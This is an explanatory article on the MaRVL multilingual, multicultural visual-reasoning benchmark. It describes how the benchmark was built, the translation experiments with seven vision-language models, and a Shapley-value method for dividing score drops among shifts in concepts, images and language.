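# Unfamiliar concepts, images and languages as a source of difficulty in multimodal benchmarks

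## How a multimodal benchmark can be hard without being built to defeat models

A multimodal benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models that handle more than one kind of input, usually images and text. Some benchmarks are hard on purpose because their builders write or keep items that particular models get wrong, a method called adversarial construction. Others are hard without this because the things shown in the images, the images themselves or the language of the text differ from the models' training data.

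MaRVL (Multicultural Reasoning over Vision and Language) is a test of this second sort and covers Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. In each item, the model has to judge whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs. In one Tamil item, both photographs illustrate the concept jallikattu, a bull-taming contest that is part of a festival in southern India. The statement, in translation, is that one of the two photos shows more than two players in yellow shirts taming a bull, and the right answer is "true". A Tamil speaker mostly just has to count shirts, but a model trained mostly on English data has to parse Tamil and recognise an event that may appear nowhere in that data, in photographs of a kind that the data may hardly contain.

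Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) introduced MaRVL in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* and found that vision-language models (which take images and text as input and answer in text or with a label) did far worse on it than on an English test of the same format. They wrote that MaRVL, "while not constructed adversarially", was extremely hard because it combined a shift in concepts, images and language variety. They concluded that MaRVL may give a more reliable estimate of how well models generalise than existing benchmarks do.

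When benchmark builders keep the items a model fails, a low score partly reflects that selection. MaRVL doesn't have this problem, but a low score on it can still have different causes. A model could fail the bull-taming item only because it can't read Tamil, even if it can reason about pairs of pictures. Another could read the Tamil but not know what bull taming looks like. Both would get the same mark, so the score alone doesn't show which ability is missing.

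### Three kinds of shift

A domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that the training and test examples follow different probability distributions. For a test made of pictures and text, it helps to specify what has changed.

A concept-distribution shift is a change in which things and events a test covers, or in how often each appears. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on image descriptions, in which a street organ was identified in a Dutch description but called "an unusual looking vehicle" in an American one. Street organs are common in Dutch towns and almost unknown in American ones, so a collection of Dutch street scenes would contain far more of them than an American collection.

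An image-source shift is a change in where the pictures come from and how people chose them, which alters how the same concept looks. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a training set with photographs of dogs and a test set with drawings of them. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. MaRVL contains a milder shift. All five of its languages have photographs of basketball, but the players and courts look very different from one language to another.

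A language-variety shift is a change in the language or dialect of the text that goes with the pictures. Someone who learned English in London and has cooked aubergines for years may hesitate over a caption about an eggplant, because the word is new to them even though they recognize the vegetable in the photograph. A model that learned from English captions has the same problem with nearly every word of a Tamil statement.

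*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar images for vision-language models, formally distinguishes unfamiliar things from unfamiliar pictures. In a semantic shift, the test categories never occur in training, so P_tr(y) = 0 for every test category y. In a covariate shift, the category is known, but the test images of it lie far from the training images. Concept-distribution shift is broader than OODBench's semantic shift because it also covers categories that are rare in the training data.

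The shorter term "concept shift" can mislead. In machine learning it usually means a change in p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct answer. For example, the correct label for a photograph of Pluto changed from "planet" to "dwarf planet" in 2006, although the photograph stayed the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives this meaning but notes that computer-vision researchers often also use the term for a change in what the objects are. MaRVL has almost no changes of the Pluto kind, because a statement about bulls is true or false by the same rule as a statement about dogs. All three of its shifts are therefore changes in the input, p(x), which textbooks would group together as covariate shift. The shifts have separate names because that category is too broad to identify what made the test hard.

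Each of these shifts depends on the model's training data as well as on the test. Image classifiers used to learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers tested them on sketches and paintings as a departure from that training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by a strict count, at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are such renditions. The share is at least 7.9%, or about 16 million images, in a web-scale collection of about 200 million, of the kind used to train CLIP (a model that learns to match pictures with captions). Sketches were therefore mostly outside the older models' training domain but are well inside CLIP's. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out, it did markedly worse on renditions, which suggests that much of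 its apparent robustness had come from familiarity.

The same caution applies to MaRVL. The models of 2021 had learned from English image captions, and had learned the true-or-false task from an English dataset called NLVR2. Jallikattu described in Tamil is very different from that training data, but it may not be unusual for a model trained on data that include Tamil web pages and their pictures.

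### NLVR2 and the ImageNet concept list

MaRVL is compared against NLVR2 (Natural Language Visual Reasoning for Real), which has the same format. Each item pairs two photographs with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement is true or false. A typical statement is that the left image has twice as many dogs as the right one and that at least two dogs are standing. To build NLVR2, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018, *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*) started with the 1,000 concepts used in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition competition, and kept 124, split evenly between animals and objects. They favoured concepts that turn up in busy scenes, such as acorns, which often lie among other acorns, over those like seawalls, which nearly always appear alone.

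For each concept, the team searched Google Images with English queries such as "group of cups" or "beagles eating". Crowdworkers removed poor images and assembled sets of eight similar ones. A writer then saw the eight as four pairs, picked two of the pairs, and wrote a sentence true of those and false of the other two. Because each sentence initially has as many true pairs as false ones, the sentence alone doesn't reveal the label, and guessing is right about 50% of the time. A second worker labelled each example again, and the team dropped those on which the two workers disagreed. The final dataset has 107,292 examples, with 29,680 different sentences and 127,502 images. Workers who judged other people's sentences were right about 96% of the time.

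Suhr and colleagues kept to ImageNet's concepts in NLVR2 so that researchers could use existing image-recognition models and the difficulty would lie in the reasoning, not in detecting objects. Models lose that help on a test that copies the format but abandons the ImageNet list, so one should expect scores to fall somewhat even if every statement stays in English.

ImageNet takes its concepts from WordNet, an English lexical database that groups synonyms into sets, called synsets, and arranges them from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers drew the challenge's first thousand synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321, dropping categories such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline in a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog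 breeds to test finer distinctions.

The final list has 120 dog breeds, the number also given in the challenge announcement from ImageNet (2012). Liu and colleagues give 147 and describe the thousand classes as a random sample. The organisers' account is preferable on both points because it is first-hand, though the argument about bias hardly depends on it. At least 12% of the classes are dogs, and the organisers included most of the extra breeds deliberately.

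The images are skewed in the same direction. The organisers queried search engines with WordNet's English synonyms and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which they added for variety. Nobody has published what share of the images came from the translated queries. Crowdworkers then checked each candidate image against a definition, and an image stayed only if a convincing majority accepted it. Liu and colleagues suspect that this rule removed some images on which people from different cultures would have disagreed. This is plausible but hard to test, because no information about the workers' backgrounds is available. Liu and colleagues also counted the languages in which each concept on the list has a Wikipedia page, and for most concepts they found 30 or fewer.

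ImageNet has remained influential since the challenge ended. Ghonim, Bejgu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Concept-pedia* that evaluations of vision-language models still relied heavily on it.

### Basic-level concepts and prototypes

Liu and colleagues draw on the psychology of categories, much of it the work of Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, to explain why a list of nouns can suit one culture better than another. A category groups objects or events with similar properties, and a concept is the mental representation of a category. The same animal belongs to categories at different levels, such as Blenheim spaniel, dog and mammal. One of these levels is the most natural to use. Adults name things at that level most often, and children learn its words first. Psychologists call it the basic level, and for English speakers looking at a spaniel it is "dog".

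ImageNet's labels are too specific even for English speakers. Liu and colleagues took 447 ImageNet concepts for which earlier researchers had collected the names people gave to the pictures. They measured how deep the labels and the names lie in WordNet's hierarchy, where deeper terms are more specific. The mean depth was 10.61 for the ImageNet labels and 8.92 for the names people used.

The basic level also varies with culture and expertise. Tzeltal Maya speakers use more specific nouns than American undergraduates for the same vine. English speakers in the naming data called a koto, a Japanese string instrument, an "instrument"; Liu and colleagues expect that Japanese speakers would say "koto", but did not test this. A concept list that stops at English speakers' basic level would miss concepts like "koto", but going below that level everywhere would add many narrow categories, such as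 "spaniel".

Some members of a category are also more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and the most typical members are the category's prototypes. Prototypes also vary between cultures, within limits. People in two countries who are asked for a picture of a house, a breakfast or a wedding will agree on the word but choose different photographs. Differences in the basic level therefore mainly affect which concepts a test contains, while differences in prototypes mainly affect what its images look like. A dataset that takes its concepts from speakers of another language but its pictures from an English image search would capture only the differences in the basic level.

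### How native speakers built MaRVL

Liu and colleagues wanted native speakers to make both choices. They first selected 18 semantic fields from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a database of vocabulary from languages around the world, so that the five languages would cover comparable topics. The fields deal with concrete objects and events, such as birds, food, clothing, sport, celebrations and musical instruments. The researchers chose these fields themselves and labelled that choice "our bias" on the corresponding slide.

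Five native speakers of each language then proposed five to ten concepts for each field, with a Wikipedia link for each concept. The concepts had to be common or representative among speakers of the language and, ideally, physical. The instructions stressed "common/popular" to keep out heritage and folklore that people rarely encounter. Each proposal counted as a vote, and the team kept the five concepts with the most votes in each field, or more if there was a tie, provided that at least two people had proposed them. Of the concepts kept, 72.4% had at least three votes.

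Next, two native speakers of each language looked for twelve photographs of each concept, using local websites, search engines or any other source. As in NLVR2, each photograph had to show several instances of the concept, the concept in use, or a varied scene. The researchers added a requirement that it show something commonly found among the language's speakers. They then removed unsuitable photographs and dropped any concept left with fewer than eight.

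The team hired two to four professional linguists per language, mostly translators, to write the statements. Each writer received eight photographs of one concept, randomly selected and paired, and had to write a statement about the concept that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Writers could skip a set that seemed too hard. Other native speakers then labelled every pair without seeing the writer's answers. Where they disagreed, they explained why, and the writer revised the item. Finally, a native speaker read through everything again.

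| Language | Concepts selected | Not in WordNet | Examples | Different statements | Human accuracy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 96 | 18.8% | 1,128 | 282 | 96.3% | 0.913 |
| Swahili | 88 | 8.0% | 1,108 | 276 | 93.0% | 0.887 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94 | 27.7% | 1,012 | 253 | 95.5% | 0.933 |
| Turkish | 90 | 21.1% | 1,180 | 295 | 97.0% | 0.954 |
| Tamil | 86 | 30.2% | 1,242 | 305 | 98.0% | 0.966 |
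| All | 454 | 21.1% | 5,670 | 1,411 | 96.0% | 0.931 |

The authors' slides give slightly lower totals (5,560 examples and 1,390 statements), but the copy of the released data in Hugging Face's *MaRVL* matches the paper. The statements use 4,914 photographs.

Of the 454 concepts selected for MaRVL, 21.1% have no entry in the English WordNet, such as Turkish oil wrestling or the siheyuan, a Chinese courtyard house. The rest do, including basketball, drums, avocados and shovels. On the whole, MaRVL's concepts also have Wikipedia pages in more languages than ImageNet's do. The MaRVL paper suggests that this is because its concepts are more prototypical, though requiring annotators to supply Wikipedia links may also have contributed. Much of the concept-distribution shift must therefore come from how often things appear and how specifically people name them, rather than from novelty.

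Language and concept are hard to separate even in a single item. A Swahili statement on MaRVL's task page is about *leso*, which the English version translates as "handkerchief", so the translated sentence describes several people "wearing handkerchiefs". The English is readable but gives a poor idea of what the photographs should contain.

The last two columns of the table come from a separate check, in which two new validators for each language labelled 200 random examples. Accuracy is the share of their answers that matched the writer's. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the writer and the two validators agreed beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest value this difference could take, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a test with half its labels true, a kappa of 0.931 means that any two of the three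 people gave the same answer about 97% of the time.

Human accuracy is thus almost the same as on NLVR2, so ambiguous or wrongly labelled items do not explain the low model scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Suhr and colleagues threw out disputed examples while Liu and colleagues had them rewritten. The validators were also native speakers, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how well people from elsewhere would do with a good translation.

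The native speakers who proposed MaRVL's concepts and chose its photographs came from two hiring platforms, Prolific and Proz. The Prolific workers lived mostly in North America and Western Europe, so some of the judgements about what is common in a culture may be those of emigrants. If this had an effect, it probably brought MaRVL a little closer to the Western datasets. The statement writers all came from Proz, whose workers nearly all lived in Indonesia, India, Turkey, China, Tanzania, Kenya and Somalia.

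No item was kept or dropped because of a model's answer. People voted on the concepts and picked the photographs, which were paired at random, and people then wrote and checked the statements. Search engines ranked some of the candidate images, but the ranking did not depend on what a vision-language model would get wrong. An image-recognition network was run over the photographs only afterwards, to plot how they differ from NLVR2's.

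MaRVL was meant to be demanding. It required complicated pictures, and writers were told to focus on the main concept so that their statements would not depend on oversimplified cues. But most of these requirements came from NLVR2, as did the format. MaRVL's statements are also slightly shorter, averaging 15.0 words against 15.8 in a sample from NLVR2, though the comparison is rough because Turkish and Tamil pack more into a word than English does.

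## The controlled translation experiment on MaRVL

When Liu and colleagues released MaRVL in 2021, they tested seven vision-language models on it. They then translated MaRVL's Chinese items into English and some of NLVR2's items into Chinese, to see how much of the models' difficulty came from the language and how much from the concepts and photographs. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is still the main support for the claim that several shifts combine to make MaRVL hard.

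### The seven models

Two of the models, mUNITER and xUNITER, were multilingual. Liu and colleagues built both from UNITER, an English vision-language model whose design follows the text model BERT. They started mUNITER from multilingual BERT and xUNITER from XLM-R, another text model trained on many languages. Training then alternated between pictures with English captions and Wikipedia text in 104 languages, so no picture had a caption in any language but English. To judge a Tamil statement about a bull, a model therefore had to link the Tamil word to the English one through text alone, and the English word to the animal through captioned pictures.

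The other five models, LXMERT, ViLBERT, VisualBERT, VL-BERT and UNITER itself, could handle only English. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) had already compared them under the same conditions, training each on 2.77 million captioned pictures from the web, and most performed about equally well. Liu and colleagues used the same captioned pictures and settings for their multilingual models, so differences in training data can't explain much of any gap between the two groups.

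All seven models worked from the output of an object detector rather than from raw photographs. The detector picked out 36 regions in each picture and converted each region into a list of numbers. It had been trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated in English, so it could represent an unfamiliar object poorly before the model compared the picture with the text.

The team then fine-tuned all seven models, which means training them further, on the English training examples of NLVR2. For each item, the model processes the statement once with the left photograph and once with the right. Each time, it multiplies a list of numbers summarising the text by one summarising the picture, entry by entry. A small network uses the two products to calculate the probability that the statement is true. The team kept the version of each model that did best on NLVR2's English validation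 examples, so nothing about the models was adjusted to suit MaRVL.

### Scores before and after machine translation

The team tested the multilingual models on MaRVL in its original languages after training them on the task only in English, a setup called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. They also tested both the multilingual and the English-only models on statements translated into English by Google's machine translation, a setup called "translate test".

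The table gives accuracy, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is the share of statements for which a model is right on every pair of photographs. The MaRVL figures are averages over the five languages.

| Model | NLVR2, English | MaRVL, original languages | MaRVL, machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER | 73.2% (37.7%) | 54.0% (5.7%) | 63.5% (18.4%) |
| xUNITER | 72.8% (35.6%) | 56.1% (7.3%) | 64.4% (17.9%) |
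| LXMERT | 71.1% (34.1%) | – | 62.2% (15.5%) |
| ViLBERT | 72.2% (35.9%) | – | 63.5% (16.6%) |
| VisualBERT | 72.7% (35.4%) | – | 62.1% (15.2%) |
| VL-BERT | 73.3% (37.1%) | – | 64.5% (19.4%) |
| UNITER | 73.7% (38.2%) | – | 64.0% (18.0%) |

Guessing gets about 50% on both tests. A score of 73% on NLVR2 was far below the human 96%, but it was real progress, since the best system that Suhr and colleagues tried when they released the dataset reached only 54.8% on the public test set. The multilingual models fell back to about that level in MaRVL's original languages.

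The results are even worse for consistency, the share of statements that a model judges correctly for every pair of photographs. Nearly every MaRVL statement comes with four pairs, two for which it is true and two for which it is false. Random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time, while giving the same answer for all four always gets two wrong. mUNITER's consistency was 5.7%, slightly below chance, although its accuracy was slightly above chance. It probably often gave the same answer for a statement regardless of the photographs.

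Machine translation recovered about half of the loss. mUNITER gained 9.5 points on average and xUNITER 8.3, which put them level with the English-only models, at 62.1% to 64.5%. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the models with either testing method. All seven models still scored roughly 8 to 11 points below their NLVR2 results.

Results differ widely between languages, which these averages don't show. The last column below gives the seven models' mean accuracy after machine translation; their mean on NLVR2 was 72.7%.

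| Language | mUNITER, original | xUNITER, original | Seven models, machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 55.0% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| Swahili | 51.5% | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 56.8% | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Turkish | 54.7% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| Tamil | 52.2% | 55.1% | 62.5% |

Each language has about 1,000 to 1,250 items, so guessing would usually score within about 3 points of 50%. mUNITER's scores in Swahili and Tamil are inside that range, so they are no evidence that it could do the task in those languages. After translation, the Turkish score is the exception, only 3.4 points below the NLVR2 score, while the Indonesian and Chinese scores are nearly 12 points below it.

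The main results have held up in later runs. *IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of multilingual tests that includes MaRVL, reported averages of 53.7% for mUNITER and 54.6% for xUNITER in the original languages, and 61.9% to 64.2% after machine translation. Its team overlaps heavily with the first one, so this is more a repetition than an independent check. *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (Song, Khanuja and Neubig, 2024) reported an average of 56.1% for xUNITER, the same as in 2021, though the scores for individual languages differed slightly.

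Some of the remaining gap of 8 to 11 points could come from machine translation rather than from unfamiliar concepts and photographs. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) measured how much translation alone can lower accuracy on xGQA, a test in which models answer questions about pictures. The researchers machine-translated the English questions into German and back, and left the pictures unchanged. The average accuracy of twelve models, including all seven from the MaRVL experiment, fell from 56.9% to 50.4%.

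Outright mistranslation explains only part of that kind of loss. The same researchers had native speakers check 200 Korean questions that had been machine-translated into English. A model trained on human-written text had answered these questions wrongly, while the same model trained on machine-translated text had answered them correctly. More than 60% contained no serious translation error. Their wording differed only a little from what people write, but that was enough to change the answer. A round trip through German involves two translations, while MaRVL's statements were translated once, so the loss on MaRVL was probably smaller than 6.5 points. It could still be a good part of the gap, so it mattered that Liu and colleagues also had some of the data translated by hand.

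### Translating by hand in both directions

The first manual translation converted all 1,012 of MaRVL's Chinese items into English. It changed the language but kept the same photographs, concepts and correct answers. The reasoning each statement requires also stayed the same, as far as a translation allows.

| Model | Chinese items, machine-translated | Chinese items, translated by hand | Difference |
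|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 59.4% | 61.7% | +2.3 |
| ViLBERT | 58.4% | 62.5% | +4.1 |
| VisualBERT | 58.5% | 59.8% | +1.3 |
| VL-BERT | 62.8% | 65.4% | +2.6 |
| UNITER | 62.8% | 63.8% | +1.0 |
| mUNITER | 62.7% | 61.3% | −1.4 |
| xUNITER | 63.3% | 64.4% | +1.1 |

This table compares two English versions of the same items, so the differences reflect the quality of the machine translation, not the effect of Chinese. Measuring the effect of Chinese requires a comparison with the original Chinese items, on which mUNITER scored 56.8% and xUNITER 55.0%. Translating the items into English by hand raised these scores by 4.5 and 9.4 points.

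The hand-translated items can also be compared with NLVR2. Both sets are in English, but the concepts, the photographs and the statements people wrote about them all differ. The seven models averaged 62.7% on the hand-translated items, 10 points below their NLVR2 average.

To test the opposite direction, the team translated 250 statements from NLVR2's test data, covering 1,000 items, into Chinese by hand. The concepts and photographs were still of the kind on which the models had trained. mUNITER's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.2% and xUNITER's from 73.0% to 57.1%. Their consistency fell from 33.2% to 6.8% and from 31.6% to 9.2%. The pictures and correct answers were unchanged, so little besides the language, and any awkwardness in the translation, can explain the loss of about 16 points in accuracy.

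That makes the NLVR2 translation the cleaner of the two comparisons. Its results also count against the idea that these models mainly lacked knowledge of Chinese culture, because the models did hardly better on translated NLVR2 sentences about things like dogs and acorns than on MaRVL's own Chinese items.

### Training in Chinese instead

A third approach, called "translate train", translates the training data instead of the test. Liu and colleagues machine-translated NLVR2's training statements into Chinese, fine-tuned the two multilingual models on them, and tested the models on MaRVL's original Chinese items. mUNITER scored 62.5% and xUNITER 61.8%, gains of about 6 and 7 points over fine-tuning in English.

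These scores are close to the same models' scores when the test was translated into English by machine or by hand. Both models scored between 61% and 65% with all three methods. If the remaining gap came mostly from bad translations of the test, translate train should have closed it, because the models read the statements as Chinese speakers had written them. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked access to culturally relevant concepts. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but also with MaRVL's Chinese statements simply requiring harder reasoning than NLVR2's.

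Bugliarello and colleagues later tested UC2, a model already trained on picture captions that its developers had machine-translated into Chinese and four other languages. After fine-tuning in English, UC2 scored 59.9% on the Chinese items, against 55.3% for mUNITER and 53.1% for xUNITER in the same tests. The Chinese captions seem to have helped, but they described pictures from the same English-language source, and UC2 still scored more than 10 points below its NLVR2 score.

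### How the authors read their results

Liu and colleagues wrote that every model except mUNITER gained only 1 to 2 points from hand translation, and that the machine translation was therefore fairly reliable. The mean change over the seven models in their table is 1.6 points, which fits that range, but LXMERT and VL-BERT gained more than 2 points and ViLBERT gained 4.1.

Differences of this size are weak evidence, since one point on this test is about ten items. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* fine-tuned each of the five English-only models ten times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The standard deviation of a model's scores was typically 0.3 points, and its best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. mUNITER's loss of 1.4 points could easily be chance. However, six of the seven models improved, so hand translation probably helped a little.

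Their more important claim is that unfamiliar concepts were "responsible for the largest share of errors", which they measured by the average drop of 10 points. The claim comes right after the passage on hand translation into English, where it makes sense as a comparison with machine translation errors, since 10 points is much more than 1.6.

The claim goes too far as a statement about errors in general. The models got 37% of the hand-translated items wrong on average, but they also got 27% of NLVR2 wrong, where the concepts were familiar and the language was English. Most of the errors on the translated items are therefore of a kind one would expect anyway, and the extra errors amount to 10 percentage points.

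The claim also can't be extended to MaRVL in its original languages. Translating NLVR2 into Chinese lowered the multilingual models' scores by 16 points, more than the 10-point gap between MaRVL's translated items and NLVR2. This doesn't show that language was simply the bigger cause, because the size of each drop depends on what else was already difficult. mUNITER scored 56.2% on NLVR2 in Chinese and 56.8% on the Chinese MaRVL items, so once the text was in Chinese, the change of concepts and photographs made no visible difference to its score. When a model is already close to guessing, its score can't fall much further, and any division of the drop between causes has to allow for that.

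### What the experiment could not separate

The hand translations isolate the effect of language but leave the effects of unfamiliar concepts and unfamiliar photographs mixed together. In an item about a siheyuan, both the type of house and its appearance may be new to a model, while in an item about basketball, only the players and the court may look unusual. Liu and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution concepts" for both images and descriptions, which covers both cases, so their 10 points could come mainly from the concepts or mainly from the way the photographs look.

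The MaRVL paper broke down the original-language scores by subject, such as food, clothing and religion, and found no subject that was easy or hard for both models in every language. On sports in Swahili, mUNITER scored 62.5% and xUNITER 37.5%. These splits are weak evidence of which concepts the models had learned, because each covers a small number of items and both models were near chance overall.

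The team translated by hand only between Chinese and English, and the Turkish scores are a reason not to generalise from Chinese. After machine translation, which presumably added some difficulty, the Turkish items were only 3.4 points harder than NLVR2. If the team had chosen Turkish for its closer study, unfamiliar concepts and photographs would have looked like a minor problem. Nobody knows why the Turkish result was so different. The Turkish concepts may be closer to those in the training data, the statements may be simpler, or Google's translation from Turkish may have been better.

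The MaRVL and NLVR2 statements were also not matched for difficulty. Suhr and colleagues analysed 800 NLVR2 sentences and found that 41% involved an exact number, 49% a spatial relation and 10% a negation. Without a similar count for MaRVL, we can't tell whether its statements involve these more or less often. The writers also worked under different conditions. NLVR2's writers earned bonuses for varied language, while MaRVL's had to keep to one concept.

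Such differences can matter to a model even if people find both tests easy. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a much stronger model from OpenAI, became less accurate as the statements in the two tests got longer. MaRVL's statements are about as long as NLVR2's on average, but length is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a statement requires.

A model can also do well on NLVR2 by learning regularities peculiar to that dataset, which don't help on other tests. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* includes results on a "contrast set" of NLVR2 items with small changes that reverse the correct answer. LXMERT scored about 15 points lower on it than on the ordinary test, and the other four models dropped to about LXMERT's level, even though the items were still in English and drawn from NLVR2. Changes made to reverse an answer probably produce unusually tricky items, so we can't assume that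 the same 15-point drop applies to MaRVL. But some of the 10 points that Liu and colleagues attributed to unfamiliar concepts may have come from losing those regularities, and would have appeared on any new set of English statements about familiar things such as dogs and cups.

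## How to divide a score gap among concepts, images and language

Liu and colleagues changed the language of their test items while keeping the concepts and photographs fixed, but they never changed the concepts without also changing the photographs. To divide a score gap among all three causes, one needs a score for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar concepts, images and language. Let A(c, i, l) be a model's accuracy, where c, i and l describe the concepts, images and language, and each is 0 if familiar from the model's training data and 1 if not. A(0, 0, 0) is then the score on a fully familiar test, and A(1, 1, 1) is the score on a test like MaRVL. The other six combinations are partly familiar.

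Familiarity is a matter of degree, but treating it as yes or no keeps the arithmetic simple. This loses little when the two versions of a test differ greatly in how familiar they are to the models, as English and Chinese versions did for the models of 2021.

### The eight test conditions

| Concepts | Photographs | Language | A way to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | NLVR2 in English |
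| Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | NLVR2 translated into Chinese |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Basketball, in photographs chosen by Chinese speakers, with English statements |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | The same photographs with Chinese statements |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Familiar | A guzheng (a Chinese zither) in American homes and concert halls, with English statements |
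| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | The same photographs with Chinese statements |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Familiar | MaRVL's Chinese items translated into English |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | MaRVL's Chinese items as released |

Liu and colleagues tested mUNITER and xUNITER only in the four conditions built from NLVR2 and MaRVL. Even the MaRVL conditions mix familiar and unfamiliar concepts, because the Chinese items cover everyday things as well as siheyuan courtyard houses.

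The missing conditions with familiar concepts in unfamiliar photographs are the easiest to build. A researcher could pick concepts that both datasets contain and compare photographs from the two sources. MaRVL's annotators tended to choose visually different pictures even for the same concept, so the two sets of photographs would differ.

An unfamiliar concept in familiar surroundings is harder to find. People take musical instruments, clothes and dishes abroad, so someone can photograph a guzheng in Chicago. But jallikattu is a local festival event, and nobody can photograph it where it isn't held. Old courtyard houses and most wild animals in their habitat can't be photographed elsewhere either. For such concepts, A(1, 0, 0) and A(1, 0, 1) have no value, so only six of the eight conditions exist. A researcher could still compare photographs of jallikattu by tourists with photographs by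 local people, but this would vary who chose the picture, not where it came from. Extrapolating from guzhengs to festivals is also risky, because the things people take abroad are probably also the ones that English-language data cover best.

Changing the pictures usually means changing the statements too, because a sentence about yellow shirts at a bull-taming contest wouldn't fit photographs of something else. The designer can write statements general enough to fit both sets of pictures, or have the same writers produce new ones under the same rules and then check that people find them equally hard. The fully familiar condition also needs new English statements prepared this way. They would be a fairer starting point than NLVR2, whose regularities the models may have learned in training.

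### Why the separate drops do not add up

Four of the eight scores exist for mUNITER and xUNITER. They come from the Chinese MaRVL items as released and from the hand translations between Chinese and English.

| Model | NLVR2, English | NLVR2, Chinese | MaRVL, English | MaRVL, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER | 72.2% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 56.8% |
| xUNITER | 73.0% | 57.1% | 64.4% | 55.0% |

Changing only the language lowers mUNITER's score by 16.0 points (72.2 − 56.2), and changing only the content lowers it by 10.9 (72.2 − 61.3). These drops sum to 26.9 points, but changing both lowers the score by 15.4 (72.2 − 56.8). The difference between the sum and the joint drop, 11.5 points, is the interaction. For xUNITER, the separate drops are 15.9 and 8.6 points, which sum to 24.5, and the joint drop is 18.0, so the interaction is 6.5 points.

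Most of this comes from the chance level. Guessing scores about 50%, so mUNITER's score could fall only 22.2 points before reaching chance. A loss of 26.9 points would have taken it to 45.3%, worse than guessing. Consistency, the share of statements for which the model judges every pair correctly, shows the same effect more clearly. mUNITER's consistency fell from 33.2% to 6.8% when only the language changed and to 17.1% when only the content changed. Adding those losses predicts an impossible consistency of −9.3%, whereas the actual figure on the Chinese MaRVL items was 6.7%.

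Because of the interaction, the share of the gap attributed to each difficulty depends on which one is removed first. Going from the Chinese MaRVL items to English items with NLVR2's content raises mUNITER's accuracy by 15.4 points in total. If one first translates the MaRVL items into English, accuracy rises by 4.5 points, and switching the content then adds 10.9, so content looks like the main problem. If one first switches the content and keeps the Chinese, accuracy falls by 0.6 points, and moving to English then adds 16.0, so language looks like the whole problem.

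| Model | Removed first | Points due to language | Points due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER | Language | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| mUNITER | Content | 16.0 | −0.6 |
| mUNITER | Average of both orders | 10.25 | 5.15 |
| xUNITER | Language | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| xUNITER | Content | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| xUNITER | Average of both orders | 12.65 | 5.35 |

All the figures in this table are calculations from the published scores. Liu and colleagues did not divide the drop in this way.

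Sometimes the practical question determines which order to use. Someone who has to use MaRVL's content and can only decide whether to translate it should expect translation to raise mUNITER's score by 4.5 points. For someone who wants to offer a model in Chinese for pictures much like its training data, the relevant figure is the 16.0-point loss. When nothing favours either order, averaging the two results is a reasonable convention.

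### Shapley shares

The averages in the table are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among several players. Each player's share is the amount it adds when it joins those before it, averaged over every order in which the players could join. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies Shapley values to drops in model performance. The players are the parts of the data that can change between training and use, and the value of a group of players is the change in performance when only those parts change.

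The shares this method assigns always sum to the total drop, and a part that doesn't change gets a share of zero. A share can be negative, since some changes make a test easier. Swapping the starting point and the end point reverses the sign of each share but doesn't change its size.

With two players, the method splits the interaction equally. Language alone lowers mUNITER's score by 16.0 points, and subtracting half of the 11.5-point interaction leaves 10.25. The same subtraction reduces content's share from 10.9 to 5.15. The equal split is a choice that the scores don't require. The gap between the two shares is easier to interpret, because it equals the difference between two scores. For mUNITER it is 5.1 points, MaRVL in English (61.3%) minus NLVR2 in Chinese (56.2%). Language has the larger share because the model scored lower on familiar content in Chinese than on unfamiliar content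 in English.

With all eight conditions, there would be six orders to average. Language comes first in two of them, last in two, and between the other two shifts in the remaining two, so its share would be

⅓[A(0,0,0) − A(0,0,1)] + ⅙[A(1,0,0) − A(1,0,1)] + ⅙[A(0,1,0) − A(0,1,1)] + ⅓[A(1,1,0) − A(1,1,1)].

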